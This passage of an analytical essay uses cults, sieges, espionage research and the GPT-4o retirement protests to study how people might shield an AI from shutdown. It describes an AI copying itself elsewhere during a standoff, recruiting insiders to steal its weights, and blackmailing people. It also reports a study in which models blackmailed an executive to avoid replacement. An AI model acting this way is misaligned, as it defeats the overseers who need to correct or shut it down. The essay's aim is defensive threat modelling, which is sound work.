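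Groups that based their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on personal revelation. If the same holds for AI, a group that depended on an AI's own revelations should be fragile. But the AI could protect itself by never naming a date. Heaven's Gate expected its spaceship within days or months, then waited two decades while its leaders kept adjusting their teachings.

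### What official pressure did at Jonestown and Waco

Martin fled Chicago because of threats to put her in a mental hospital, and the 1956 book attributed the end of her group to such legal troubles. Two other American movements reacted to official pressure, with far worse results.

#### Jonestown

Jim Jones, the leader of a church called the Peoples Temple, moved about a thousand followers from California to a remote settlement in Guyana in the 1970s. He told them that enemies in the US government were coming to destroy them, and made them rehearse mass suicide. Deborah Layton escaped in May 1978 and described the rehearsals in a sworn statement the next month.

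Congressman Leo Ryan visited Jonestown in November 1978 with journalists and worried relatives. Most residents said they were happy, but more than a dozen asked to leave with him. They were a tiny share of the community, but Jones treated their leaving as a catastrophe. Temple gunmen shot and killed Ryan and four others at a nearby airstrip, and Jones told his followers that soldiers would come and torture their children. More than 900 people died that day, most of them from cyanide, and about a third were children.

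Calling all of these deaths suicide is misleading. Adults gave the poison to the children first, and armed guards stood around the crowd. On a recording of the meeting, one woman, Christine Miller, argues that the children deserve to live, and others shout her down. Anyone who agreed with her had good reason to stay silent. Some people may have died willingly, but nobody can tell how many.

After investigating in 1979, staff of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs criticised how the State Department had handled warnings about Jonestown. Better handling might have helped, but it is not clear what officials could safely have done by November 1978. A visit gave unhappy members a chance to leave, but Jones saw it as the start of the attack he had predicted.

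#### Waco

The Branch Davidians, a religious group near Waco, Texas, believed that their leader, David Koresh, could interpret the Book of Revelation's prophecies about the end of the world. On 28 February 1993, federal agents from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) raided their home to search for illegal weapons and arrest Koresh. Four agents and six Davidians died. The raid looked like the armed assault by a sinful government that Koresh had taught his followers to expect.

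The FBI then surrounded the building for 51 days. By 23 March its negotiators had got 35 people out, including 21 children. But the commanders used force to speed things up, sometimes straight after the negotiators had made progress. On 21 March seven people came out, and that night the FBI played loud music at those still inside. It also cut off the electricity and crushed the Davidians' cars with armoured vehicles. The negotiators objected that this punished people for cooperating. After 23 March nobody else came out until the end of the siege.

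On 19 April the FBI pumped tear gas into the building. A fire broke out several hours later, and about 75 people died that day. Barker notes that the dead included 25 children whom the authorities had intended to rescue. Barker sees Waco as a case in which law-enforcement officers failed to recognise how members' strongly held beliefs could affect their reactions.

The official reviews divided the blame. The Treasury Department found that the ATF's commanders had gone ahead with the raid even though they knew the Davidians were expecting it. The Justice Department's review documented the conflict between the negotiators and the tactical commanders. One of its outside experts, the psychiatrist Alan Stone, thought the FBI had treated the Davidians like ordinary criminals who would give in to a show of force. The FBI's own behavioural specialists had warned during the siege that more pressure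 could cost lives. In 2000 special counsel John Danforth concluded that Davidians had started the fire and that government agents had not shot at them that day.

The FBI's impatience had some basis. Koresh had promised to surrender on 2 March if radio stations broadcast his sermon, and then said that God had told him to wait. On 14 April he promised to come out after writing an explanation of the seven seals in the Book of Revelation. Many officials thought he was stalling again. One survivor escaped the fire with a computer disk containing the first part of the text, so Koresh had at least been writing it, though that does not prove he would have kept his word.

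### How the Freemen standoff ended

Three years later the FBI faced another armed group on a ranch near Jordan, Montana. The Freemen rejected the federal government's authority and had issued large numbers of fraudulent cheques. In March 1996 agents lured two of their leaders away from the main buildings and arrested them. About 20 people stayed on the ranch, including a few children.

This time the FBI kept its agents at a distance and did not surround the buildings with armoured vehicles. It let relatives visit and brought in dozens of go-betweens, including a state senator and figures from the far right whom the Freemen might trust. It also consulted scholars of religion who explained that the Freemen's odd legal theories were part of a religious faith. The FBI did not cut the electricity until June.

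Towards the end, agents flew Edwin Clark, one of the Freemen, to meet LeRoy Schweitzer, a jailed leader, and then let Clark return to the ranch. This allowed the group to surrender with Schweitzer's approval. The last 16 people came out on 13 June, after 81 days in which nobody fired a shot. The Freemen could tell themselves that they were continuing their fight in court.

The comparison suggests that negotiators do better when they don't punish the people who stay for someone else's decision to leave, and when they make leaving compatible with people's beliefs. Something similar helped the Mafia witness Tommaso Buscetta, who could say he was being loyal to the Mafia's true values.

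However, the two groups differed in ways unrelated to tactics. No federal agents had died in Montana, so the Freemen faced lighter punishment and the FBI was under less pressure to act. Two of the Freemen's leaders were already in jail, and the group had no single prophet like Koresh. Patience might have failed at Waco, and a more aggressive siege in Montana might also have ended peacefully. Still, the negotiators at Waco were getting people out before the FBI increased the pressure, which makes it more likely that tactics mattered.

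An AI could prepare its defenders for a shutdown by predicting that armed officials would come for it, and a dramatic raid would then seem to confirm the prediction. Waiting would be riskier than it was in the 81-day Freemen standoff in Montana, because an AI with a network connection could use that time to copy itself elsewhere. The authorities would have to cut the connection before they could safely wait for the defenders to give up.

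### Aum Shinrikyo after the sarin attack

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Police arrested the movement's founder, Shoko Asahara, two months later. He never returned to his followers, and the government executed him in 2018.

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan before the attack and only about a thousand a few years later. Exposure, arrests and the loss of its property seem to have driven most members away. But the movement survived, changing its name to Aleph in 2000, and a faction that wanted to distance itself from Asahara split off in 2007. In recent years Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency has put the total membership of the successor groups at about 1,650.

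Some of these people joined after 1995, which may be more worrying than staying on from the original movement, because they chose a group whose founder had already ordered mass murder. Some long-standing members doubted that Asahara was guilty, or thought a guru's actions had a purpose that ordinary people could not understand. Others had lived in the movement for years and had few friends elsewhere, while local residents campaigned to keep them out of the neighbourhood.

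If an AI lost 90% of its defenders after a similar attack, the authorities might reasonably call that loss a success. But the 10% who stayed would matter much more than Asahara's remaining followers if they had a copy of the model weights, because they could use it to restart the AI, while Asahara's followers could not bring him back with his photographs and teachings.

### Political leaders in death and defeat

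Loyalty can outlast a leader in ordinary politics too. Juan Perón of Argentina died in 1974 and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela in 2013, but many people still identify with the movements the two men founded. The usual explanation, which goes back to Weber, is that such a movement survives by becoming an organisation with rules and offices. The political scientist Caitlin Andrews-Lee argues instead that followers can stay attached to the founder, and that a new leader can revive this attachment.

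In *The Revival of Charisma* (2019), Andrews-Lee tested this with survey experiments among followers of the two movements. They heard randomly chosen versions of a message from an imaginary politician. Some versions promised bold action to solve people's problems, some linked the politician to the founder, and others did neither. Bold promises and reminders of the founder strengthened followers' attachment to their movement and support for the politician.

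The experiments do not show that anyone would take risks for the new leader. Andrews-Lee's later book on the two movements argues that successors chosen by the founder, such as Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, tend to struggle, while ambitious politicians who emerge years later during a crisis can do much better. A new AI system that presented itself as the return of one the authorities had deleted might also do well, particularly if people were unhappy with what had replaced it.

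Failure can wear down this kind of attachment, but slowly. The historian Ian Kershaw traced Adolf Hitler's popularity in *The "Hitler Myth"* (1987), using secret reports on public opinion by Nazi officials and reports from the regime's exiled opponents. Many Germans disliked the Nazi party but admired Hitler, and blamed his subordinates for whatever went wrong. People often said that things would be different if only the Führer knew. Users of an AI might similarly blame its developer for anything harmful it did.

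Hitler was probably most popular after the defeat of France in 1940. His standing began to fall when the war in the Soviet Union did not end in the winter of 1941, and fell much further after the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, for which many people held him personally responsible. It recovered briefly after the failed attempt to kill him in July 1944. At a memorial ceremony near his Alpine home in March 1945, an officer called for a "Sieg Heil" to the Führer and nobody answered.

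This supports Weber's view that a charismatic leader who keeps failing will lose his followers' belief. It also shows roughly how long this can take, which Weber did not. More than three years of disasters passed between the first winter in the Soviet Union and that silent ceremony, and the disasters reached almost every German family. An AI whose failures mostly hurt other people might keep its reputation for longer.

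The reports that Kershaw used probably understate people's doubts, because criticising Hitler could lead to prison or execution. Belief in him may therefore have declined earlier than the reports suggest. Even after that belief had largely gone, most soldiers and officials kept obeying orders until the last weeks of the war. They feared the regime's courts and the Soviet army, and many still thought it was their duty to defend their country.

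## Espionage case files: why trusted insiders betray, and what brings them back

Koresh's followers lived among other believers, but a spy inside a government agency usually acts alone, among colleagues who would be horrified to find out. An engineer who secretly copied an AI's weights before a shutdown would be in much the same position as the spy, so spies are probably a better guide to that engineer's behaviour than members of religious movements.

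### What the case files leave out

Researchers learn about spies from court records, press reports, official databases and prison interviews. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people the authorities identified. Spies who were never identified may have been more careful, or happier with what they were doing.

*The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, draws partly on Project Slammer, an American government study that interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies. The article focuses on people who spied mainly out of self-interest, and identifies three conditions that lead to espionage: character problems, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. But many people who meet these conditions never betray anyone, and warning signs may look obvious only after an arrest.

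Spies are also extremely rare. American authorities arrested 20 in the peak years of 1984 and 1985 combined, while about 1.2 million people held top secret clearances in 2015. Suppose 20 of those 1.2 million were spies, and a psychological test identified all 20 but wrongly flagged 1% of loyal staff. It would flag about 12,000 innocent people, or 600 for every spy. At an AI company with 3,000 employees, the same test would flag about 30 people even if every employee was loyal.

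### Who spied, and why

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a US Defense Department research centre, is the largest public study. It covers 209 Americans, including a few who fled, died or received immunity before a court could convict them. Herbig divided them into three groups by when they began spying.

| Began spying | People | Money was the strongest motive | Divided loyalties were the strongest motive | Volunteered |
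|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 51% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 64% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 59% |

Researchers judged each spy's strongest motive from public sources, and sometimes the only evidence was the spy's own later justification. Most people in the latest group had more than one motive. Only 10% spied for money alone, down from 35% in the 1980s, and 68% received no payment.

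Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that an American puts before the United States. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an army research centre, gave Israel classified documents from 1979 to 1985 without taking money. He told the judge, "I thought I was helping the state of Israel without harming the United States." Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn also spied without pay, for Cuba, for three decades because they believed in its revolution.

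Immigration explains only part of the rise in divided loyalties. Of the 30 people in the latest group who had this motive to any degree, 13 were born in the United States. Part of the rise may come from a change in what the database counts. Almost everyone in the first two groups had passed or tried to pass government secrets to a foreign state, but the latest group includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export laws or worked as unregistered foreign agents. Herbig acknowledges that this broader definition may have affected the results.

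Wanting to please someone also became a more common motive. It played at least a minor part for six of the 68 people in the first group and 22 of the 67 in the last. Many of them said they were just helping a spouse, a friend or an ally. An engineer who was fond of an AI could easily describe copying its weights the same way.

More than half of the spies volunteered, and friends or relatives recruited about a third of the rest. An AI might therefore gain an insider without asking for one, if an employee decided that it needed saving. The volunteers who spied for foreign governments often gave themselves away by contacting an embassy that the FBI was watching or by offering secrets to an undercover agent. The authorities stopped 28% of the spies in the latest group before they had passed on anything. An employee who volunteered to help an AI might never have to approach an outsider, because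 talking to the AI would be part of the job.

Blackmail seems to matter much less than it does in spy films. Coercion was the strongest motive for five people in the first group and for nobody who began after 1979. Herbig attributes the decline to two common threats losing their force, as foreign governments could no longer punish relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain and exposure as gay became less ruinous. That is a reason to expect less blackmail by foreign states, but an AI with access to people's private messages might find other secrets to use.

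### Ordinary influence

Intelligence officers traditionally sum up the reasons for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (usually blackmail) and ego. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Burkett argues that the list is no longer useful because it reduces people to their weaknesses. Drawing on the psychologist Robert Cialdini, Burkett thinks ordinary social influence explains more. People tend to return favours, trust those they like or respect, follow the example of others and try to act consistently with what they have already done.

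One of Burkett's examples is Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began selling secrets to the Americans in 1953. The traditional explanation is that he needed money to support both a wife and a mistress. Burkett points out that Popov's American contact shared his anger at the Soviet regime's treatment of peasants and reminded him of his older brother, who had opposed the regime.

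Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make a single sale for $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy. The Soviet officer who dealt with him flattered him and treated his safety as their shared concern. Ames kept spying until his arrest in 1994 and received an estimated $2.7 million. He named the Soviet agents he considered a danger to himself, and all but one were executed, according to Wilder.

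Even the money meant more to Ames than what it could buy. In an interview Herbig quotes, he said it showed "Rick Ames was not a failure".

Burkett's argument is plausible but hard to test. Almost any friendly relationship involves favours and respect, so the theory can explain nearly every case after the fact. Burkett also doesn't compare people who became spies with people who had similar friendships but refused. The older list may still explain why many people start spying, while personal relationships may better explain why they continue.

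Letters from Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for about 15 years, show how strong such a relationship can be. In March 2000 he complained to his Russian contacts, "I hate silence", and described "a long and lonely time". He depended on them but could rarely reach them. An AI could answer its helper at any hour until somebody cut the connection.

Burkett also warns that people forced into spying tend to be resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. If so, a technician being blackmailed by an AI should be easier to win back than one who considers it a friend.

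Burkett's account of consistency is also useful to security staff. If serious betrayals often grow out of small favours, employers benefit from hearing about the first favour. An employee who has bent a rule for an AI should be able to admit it without being ruined, because someone who can't admit a small breach has more reason to hide the next one.

### Regret and the lack of a way out

David Charney, a psychiatrist in Virginia, has spent decades treating people who work in intelligence. As a consultant to the defence, he also met three imprisoned spies: the FBI agents Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts, and Brian Regan, a former Air Force sergeant. In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010), he says he could visit each for up to two hours a week over a year. He supplemented these interviews with published accounts of most other known American cases.

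Charney believes spying usually begins with an "intolerable sense of personal failure", as he told CBS News in *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*. A man's marriage, career or finances go wrong, often several at once, and he blames his employer. (About 95% of spies are men according to Charney, and 91% according to Herbig.) Spying seems to him to solve everything by offering money, revenge and proof that he is cleverer than his bosses.

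The excitement fades once the crisis has passed. *Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, from the website of NOIR4USA, which Charney founded, describes a spy who asks himself what he was thinking and realises he cannot get out. Telling his foreign contact that it was a mistake could be dangerous. Confessing to his employer would end his career and probably put him in prison, which would also hurt his family. He decides to keep spying and hope for the best.

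Years of secrecy then wear him down. NOIR4USA's *Factors Driving for Reconciliation* describes uncertainty as the worst part, because even a careful spy can lose everything if someone on the other side defects and names him. He can't talk to his wife or friends about his spying, and he begins to suspect that his sympathetic contact is just using him. As he gets older, the beliefs that once justified the risk may seem foolish.

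Charney's evidence is detailed, but three men are a very small sample. They were also talking to someone who worked for their defence, so they had a reason to emphasise their distress and regret. Prison may have produced some of that regret. Charney points out that several spies stopped spying for long periods before anyone caught them, which he interprets as a secret wish to escape, though they may also have stopped out of fear.

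Herbig's database partly supports the idea of a crisis. A third of the 209 people had trouble with debt in the months before they began spying, 10% had marital problems and 9% had recently separated or divorced. Fewer than a fifth of cases had a recorded event that seemed to set off the spying, such as a sudden financial emergency or a conflict at work. Much of this information is missing, so the true figures could be considerably higher. But the study has no comparison group of loyal colleagues, many of whom must also have had debts and unhappy marriages.

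Regret is unlikely to be universal either. Wilder describes some spies as psychopaths, people with little capacity for guilt, and gives John Walker as an example. Walker, who sold US Navy secrets and recruited members of his own family, seemed to regret running out of money rather than spying. He blamed his arrest on the Soviets for cutting off his money, saying he could otherwise have kept paying "the old lady", who reported him to the FBI.

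#### A confession without prison

Charney proposes a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, or NOIR, where spies could turn themselves in without going to prison. They would lose their jobs and security clearances, give up the money they had earned from spying and pay heavy fines. The government would monitor their finances for life, and some might need new identities. The office would be away from the agencies' buildings so that a spy's colleagues would not find out.

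Removing prison is essential to the plan because Charney thinks most spies would rather risk being caught than confess and face an uncertain sentence. He also expects the office to help before anyone uses it. According to NOIR4USA's *Benefits of the NOIR Concept*, spies who knew there was a way out would think harder about their situation, and those considering it might give their foreign contacts less.

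Several former officials were scathing about the idea. In the Newsweek article *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back With Promise of No Jail*, Mike Rochford, who used to catch spies for the FBI, told Stein it was "totally absurd" in a democracy based on the rule of law. Kevin Hulbert, a former CIA officer, compared it to offering serial killers an amnesty if they agreed to stop killing. He objected especially to pardoning someone like Ames, whose information had led to the deaths of people who trusted the CIA.

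A former counterintelligence official raised the more practical problem that someone might sell secrets, get rich and use the office to escape if things went badly. Taking back the money would reduce this temptation, but only if investigators could find all of it. If Charney is right that most spies are caught through information from defectors, a spy who planned to confess at the last moment could also easily leave it too late, because that information arrives without warning.

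The objection about justice is harder to answer. The families of people a spy betrayed could reasonably feel that the state had traded away their claim to justice, even though imprisoning him would not bring those people back. Italy had already accepted a milder version of this trade when it gave Mafia witnesses shorter sentences. Charney goes further by ruling out prison from the start, even for the worst offenders.

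Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, initially disliked the idea but told Stein that Charney had overcome nearly all his objections. He thought it would work best with the most damaging spies, such as Ames and Hanssen, who both had misgivings and stopped spying for a while. Most of the intelligence veterans Stein consulted expected ideological spies to ignore the offer. Charney replied that ideological spies are human too and may have deeper reasons for what they do.

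No government seems to have tried the plan, so nobody knows how many spies would come forward. Harsh punishment doesn't deter everyone. Wilder reports that Ames's arrest prompted another CIA officer, Harold Nicholson, to start spying, because he thought he could avoid capture better than Ames had.

Losing money might not be much of a penalty for someone hiding an AI. If they acted from affection or conviction, their reward would be that the AI was still running, and they would keep it if they confessed without giving up the copy. An offer of leniency should therefore require them to hand over the weights and name anyone else who has them. If that led investigators to every copy, it would undo the betrayal, whereas a spy can't take back secrets that a foreign government has already read.

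### Protecting the weights at AI companies

Researchers at an AI company use the model weights to train and test the system, and engineers use them to serve it to customers. Administrators may also have access to the weights because they run the machines or control permissions. If the company rents its computers, some of the cloud provider's staff may too.

Vetting the people on an official access list will miss some of those who pose a threat. In Herbig's latest group, 44% did not hold a current security clearance when they began spying. Some relied on accomplices for secrets, some remembered them from earlier jobs, and some stole them. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger without a clearance, took classified papers that his employer had told him to destroy and offered them to the Soviets.

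In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google used to train AI, while secretly working with technology companies in China and setting up one of his own. He was seeking business success and had also told a Chinese government talent programme that he wanted to help the country build up its computing power. Ding showed no sign of acting for the sake of an AI, unlike Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

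The Ding case is good evidence that a trusted employee of a leading AI company could remove valuable secrets over many months. Someone who wanted to rescue an AI could exploit the same kind of access as someone who wanted to start a company. However, the files Ding took were not model weights, and the case is not evidence that employees would steal secrets out of loyalty to an AI.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. It also recommends making the weights harder to extract through the software that employees use, and setting up an insider threat programme. These measures would work whether a thief wanted money or wanted to save the AI.

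Some companies have adopted similar measures. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its model weights required approval from two people. But that month it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that this level of security had to withstand, which suggests that such insiders are hard to stop.

Suppose one in 100 authorised employees would help somebody steal the weights. If a company chose two of these employees at random and their loyalties were independent, the chance that both would help is one in 10,000. But the two might be close friends, or the same AI might have won over both. If one person's willingness to help made the other 30% likely to help, the chance would rise to about one in 330. The company could reduce this risk by choosing the second person from a different team, preferably one that rarely works with the model.

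#### Noticing an insider in trouble

Personnel-security researchers also recommend paying attention to employees' lives. Wilder counts medical and personal support for troubled staff among the intelligence agencies' protections against espionage. If Charney is right about crises, helping an employee through a divorce or a serious debt could prevent a betrayal, and it would be a decent thing to do even if he is wrong. Colleagues often notice that someone is struggling, but Herbig points out that people are reluctant to report one another. They might be more willing if a report led to help rather than dismissal.

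Some of the usual warning signs would be much less useful for spotting someone defending an AI. About a fifth of the people in Herbig's study showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. Someone who copied an AI out of affection would have no sudden wealth or foreign contacts to detect. A company might instead notice an unusual interest in where the backups were kept, or repeated attempts to get around limits on the AI.

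A company could also look for employees who seemed too fond of its AI, but this would be unfair and probably counterproductive. Many people who think an AI deserves moral consideration would never steal it. If they expected their employer to treat that opinion as a security risk, they would hide it, and the company would be less likely to hear about a real problem.

#### When the AI is the insider

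Recent research has applied the idea of an insider threat to AI systems themselves. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 AI models access to email and sensitive information in fictional companies. Some models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, or leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, then tested safeguards based on those for human employees. In the blackmail scenario, ten models chose blackmail about 39% of the time on average. When they could instead report their concern to an outside body that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%. Charney's plan relies on a similar idea, that fewer insiders will betray if they have a safe alternative.

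Both studies measure what the AI does, and neither tests whether an employee would take its side. The model blackmails the fictional executive, but it might be easier for a real model to approach a sympathetic engineer, who could approve its request for access or keep a copy of its weights.

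## People who have already defended AI systems

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, took an AI's side. While testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, he became convinced that it was sentient. His managers disagreed. Lemoine found LaMDA a lawyer because, he said, it had asked for one, and in June he published transcripts of his conversations with it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him in July.

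Lemoine is probably the closest real case to an insider defending an AI against its developer. But he sought publicity, which someone hiding a copy would avoid. Google was also not about to switch LaMDA off, so he had no need to steal anything to save it.

Users of companion apps have had more to lose. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app for creating an AI friend or partner, removed the app's erotic role-play feature. Many users felt that their companion had died, according to research reviewed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. Soulmate, a smaller rival, shut down that September. Some of its users tried to recreate their companions on another service, and others grieved for someone they thought was gone for good.

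These two reactions would matter in a shutdown, because people who think the companion is the model can keep it only by keeping the model running. Those who think of it as a personality and a set of memories can move it to another AI, and may not care what happens to the original model.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested within hours. A student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

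Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

This was the movement's only victory, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). It was also easy for OpenAI to grant, because the protesters were customers who could cancel their subscriptions, and the company still had the model's weights and the computers to run it. A government that ordered a shutdown for safety reasons would not risk losing subscribers.

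In late September users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and described it as a safety measure. According to a case file from the #Keep4o Community (2026), Altman said in October that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o and promised plenty of notice if that changed.

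On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users on Reddit planned demonstrations at OpenAI's offices, and campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions together. This time OpenAI went ahead and removed the model on 13 February.

More than 20,000 people had signed a petition to keep the model. About thirty came to a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, bringing signs and hundreds of paper cranes. Many signers must live too far away to attend, so the comparison exaggerates the drop in support. Still, standing on a pavement for an evening takes much more commitment than signing a petition, and far less than hiding a server.

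### From access to open weights

Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not shut it down completely. Developers could still pay to use it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Some business customers also kept access to it in ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI.

According to QbitAI, the campaign's supporters first wanted the model back, then wanted OpenAI to stop answering with a different model, and then asked the company to publish the weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation requested the weights of the March 2025 version, under a licence that would let anyone use them. If OpenAI was still undecided, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete them. In October a supporter proposed an archive policy for retired models and compared it to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe.

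QbitAI sees the campaigners as asking for less and less. They do ask less of OpenAI's staff, who would not have to run the model for them if OpenAI published the weights. But publishing the weights would let copies spread and make a later shutdown much harder. By persuading OpenAI, the campaigners would lawfully obtain weights that an insider would have to steal.

The coalition argued that publication would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's risks as low for cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. But that assessment dates from August 2024 and predates the version the coalition wants. In the same assessment, OpenAI rated the model's ability to persuade people as a medium risk.

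So far only a small part of the movement seems interested in the weights. By October 2026 the petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, while *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition to publish the weights for non-commercial research, had 472. Wu found that only 3.5% of posts making a demand sought long-term preservation or a way to use the model independently.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance also received a written submission about the #Keep4o campaign, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user's post on a Google developer forum. The post describes the submission as a complaint about abrupt, opaque retirements and their effects on users' trust and access and on the welfare of AI systems. There is no sign that governments paid it special attention, and a speaker in *Setting the Scene*, the UN's recording of the opening session, mentions about 1,600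 written contributions.

The forum post then argues that Google should keep its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who want to defend other AI systems can now copy the GPT-4o campaign's arguments and methods, which would make the next campaign quicker to organise.

### What the protesters objected to

Lai studied the first protest by collecting 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend, partner or source of comfort. About 13% described practical dependence on it, such as using it as a partner in a creative business. Some posts did both, and about two-thirds did neither.

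Many of the attached users thought their companion could not exist without this particular model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai thinks this explains why few people talked about moving their companions elsewhere, as some Soulmate users had done. They could only try to make OpenAI reverse its decision.

Lai also tested whether people who complained about losing their choice of model protested differently. A program that searched the posts for keywords found that 27.7% of those mentioning lost choice also used words about rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of the others. The two groups of posts did not clearly differ in how often they used the language of grief or friendship.

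The contrast was greatest for posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these, of which 16 (51.6%) made claims about rights. People who say that a company forced something on them may also be likely to say that it ignored their rights, whatever first made them angry. Lai therefore describes the result as an association in the analysis, but in the conclusion calls the forced loss of choice a key catalyst of the protests. The #keep4o community (2026) went further, writing in a press release that Lai's analysis proved the uprising was "mathematically predictable".

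Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and many more posts, with 61,846 from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the model the posts were about, to sort them into categories. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% mentioned the lack of an adequate replacement. A post could give two reasons.

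When people made demands, they asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility slightly more often than they asked for the model back. These figures are provisional because Wu had checked the reasons against a human reader's judgement in a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the demands. The campaign's case file uses the same posts, so it does not independently confirm them.

The two studies suggest that some people were defending GPT-4o and others were mainly angry with OpenAI. Altman's promise to give plenty of notice probably made the anger worse. In South Vietnam, fighters who surrendered and found the government had broken its promises went back to the Communists. OpenAI's customers had less at stake, but they too had reason to doubt the company's next promise.

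Some of OpenAI's staff also mocked the campaign. One, who posts under the name roon, wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. The day after the company announced the model's retirement, another employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach, according to the campaign's press release. About 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's study objected to people portraying users as addicted, deluded or fake. If Berman and Laitin are right that outside hostility can strengthen a group, these jokes may have helped the campaign continue.

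### How many users wanted GPT-4o?

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners reply that most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and could not choose it. They add that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back manually.

Both sides could be right. If OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of all 800 million users, it represented 800,000 people. If, say, 40 million users paid for a subscription that included GPT-4o, those 800,000 would be 2% of the people who could choose it. That is still a small minority, but 800,000 is a very large number of people for a company to disappoint, and many times more than an AI would need to help it hide.

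Choosing a model each day shows only a preference for it. Some of the people who did so may have liked its jokes or been too busy to test a replacement, and most did not join the campaign.

The campaigners mainly argue that GPT-4o helped people, especially autistic and disabled users, in ways that newer models did not. Their survey had 645 respondents. Of those with a disability or health condition who had tried an alternative, 95% said the alternative could not replace GPT-4o. Three-quarters of respondents said their relationships with other people had improved while they had stable access. The campaigners propose that OpenAI charge extra for the old model and limit each subscriber's daily use so that the company would not lose money.

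The survey is weak evidence about users as a whole, because people who loved GPT-4o had the most reason to complete it. In one of the campaign's testimonies, a caregiver says that five years of irritable bowel syndrome ended after two weeks with the model. But many of the more modest accounts are believable, and someone who relied on GPT-4o to organise their thoughts would have lost something real when it went. The paid plan might satisfy these people if cost were the only problem, but it would be no use if the authorities thought the model was dangerous.

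### How GPT-4o was misaligned

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it praise almost anything users said and go along with obviously dangerous decisions. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted that the answers had been overly supportive but insincere. It had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions during training, so the model learned to please people even when this didn't help them. This fits the definition of misalignment, since neither OpenAI nor most users wanted a model that encouraged bad decisions.

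Withdrawing the update did not end the complaints. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) refers to eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The summary presents GPT-4o's retirement as a response to these harms, but OpenAI cited only low usage and improvements to newer models in its announcement. The allegations alone do not prove that GPT-4o caused the deaths.

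Most campaigners would deny that they were defending a misaligned AI. In their press release, they deny that GPT-4o was excessively flattering or emotionally dangerous, and say that critics mistook a valuable aid for flattery. Some of them may be right about their own use of it. But people who are flattered have reason to enjoy it, and may be the last to notice the fault. Residents of the neighbourhood Pablo Escobar built continued to admire him despite what he had done to strangers, and people whom GPT-4o had comforted could similarly discount the lawsuits.

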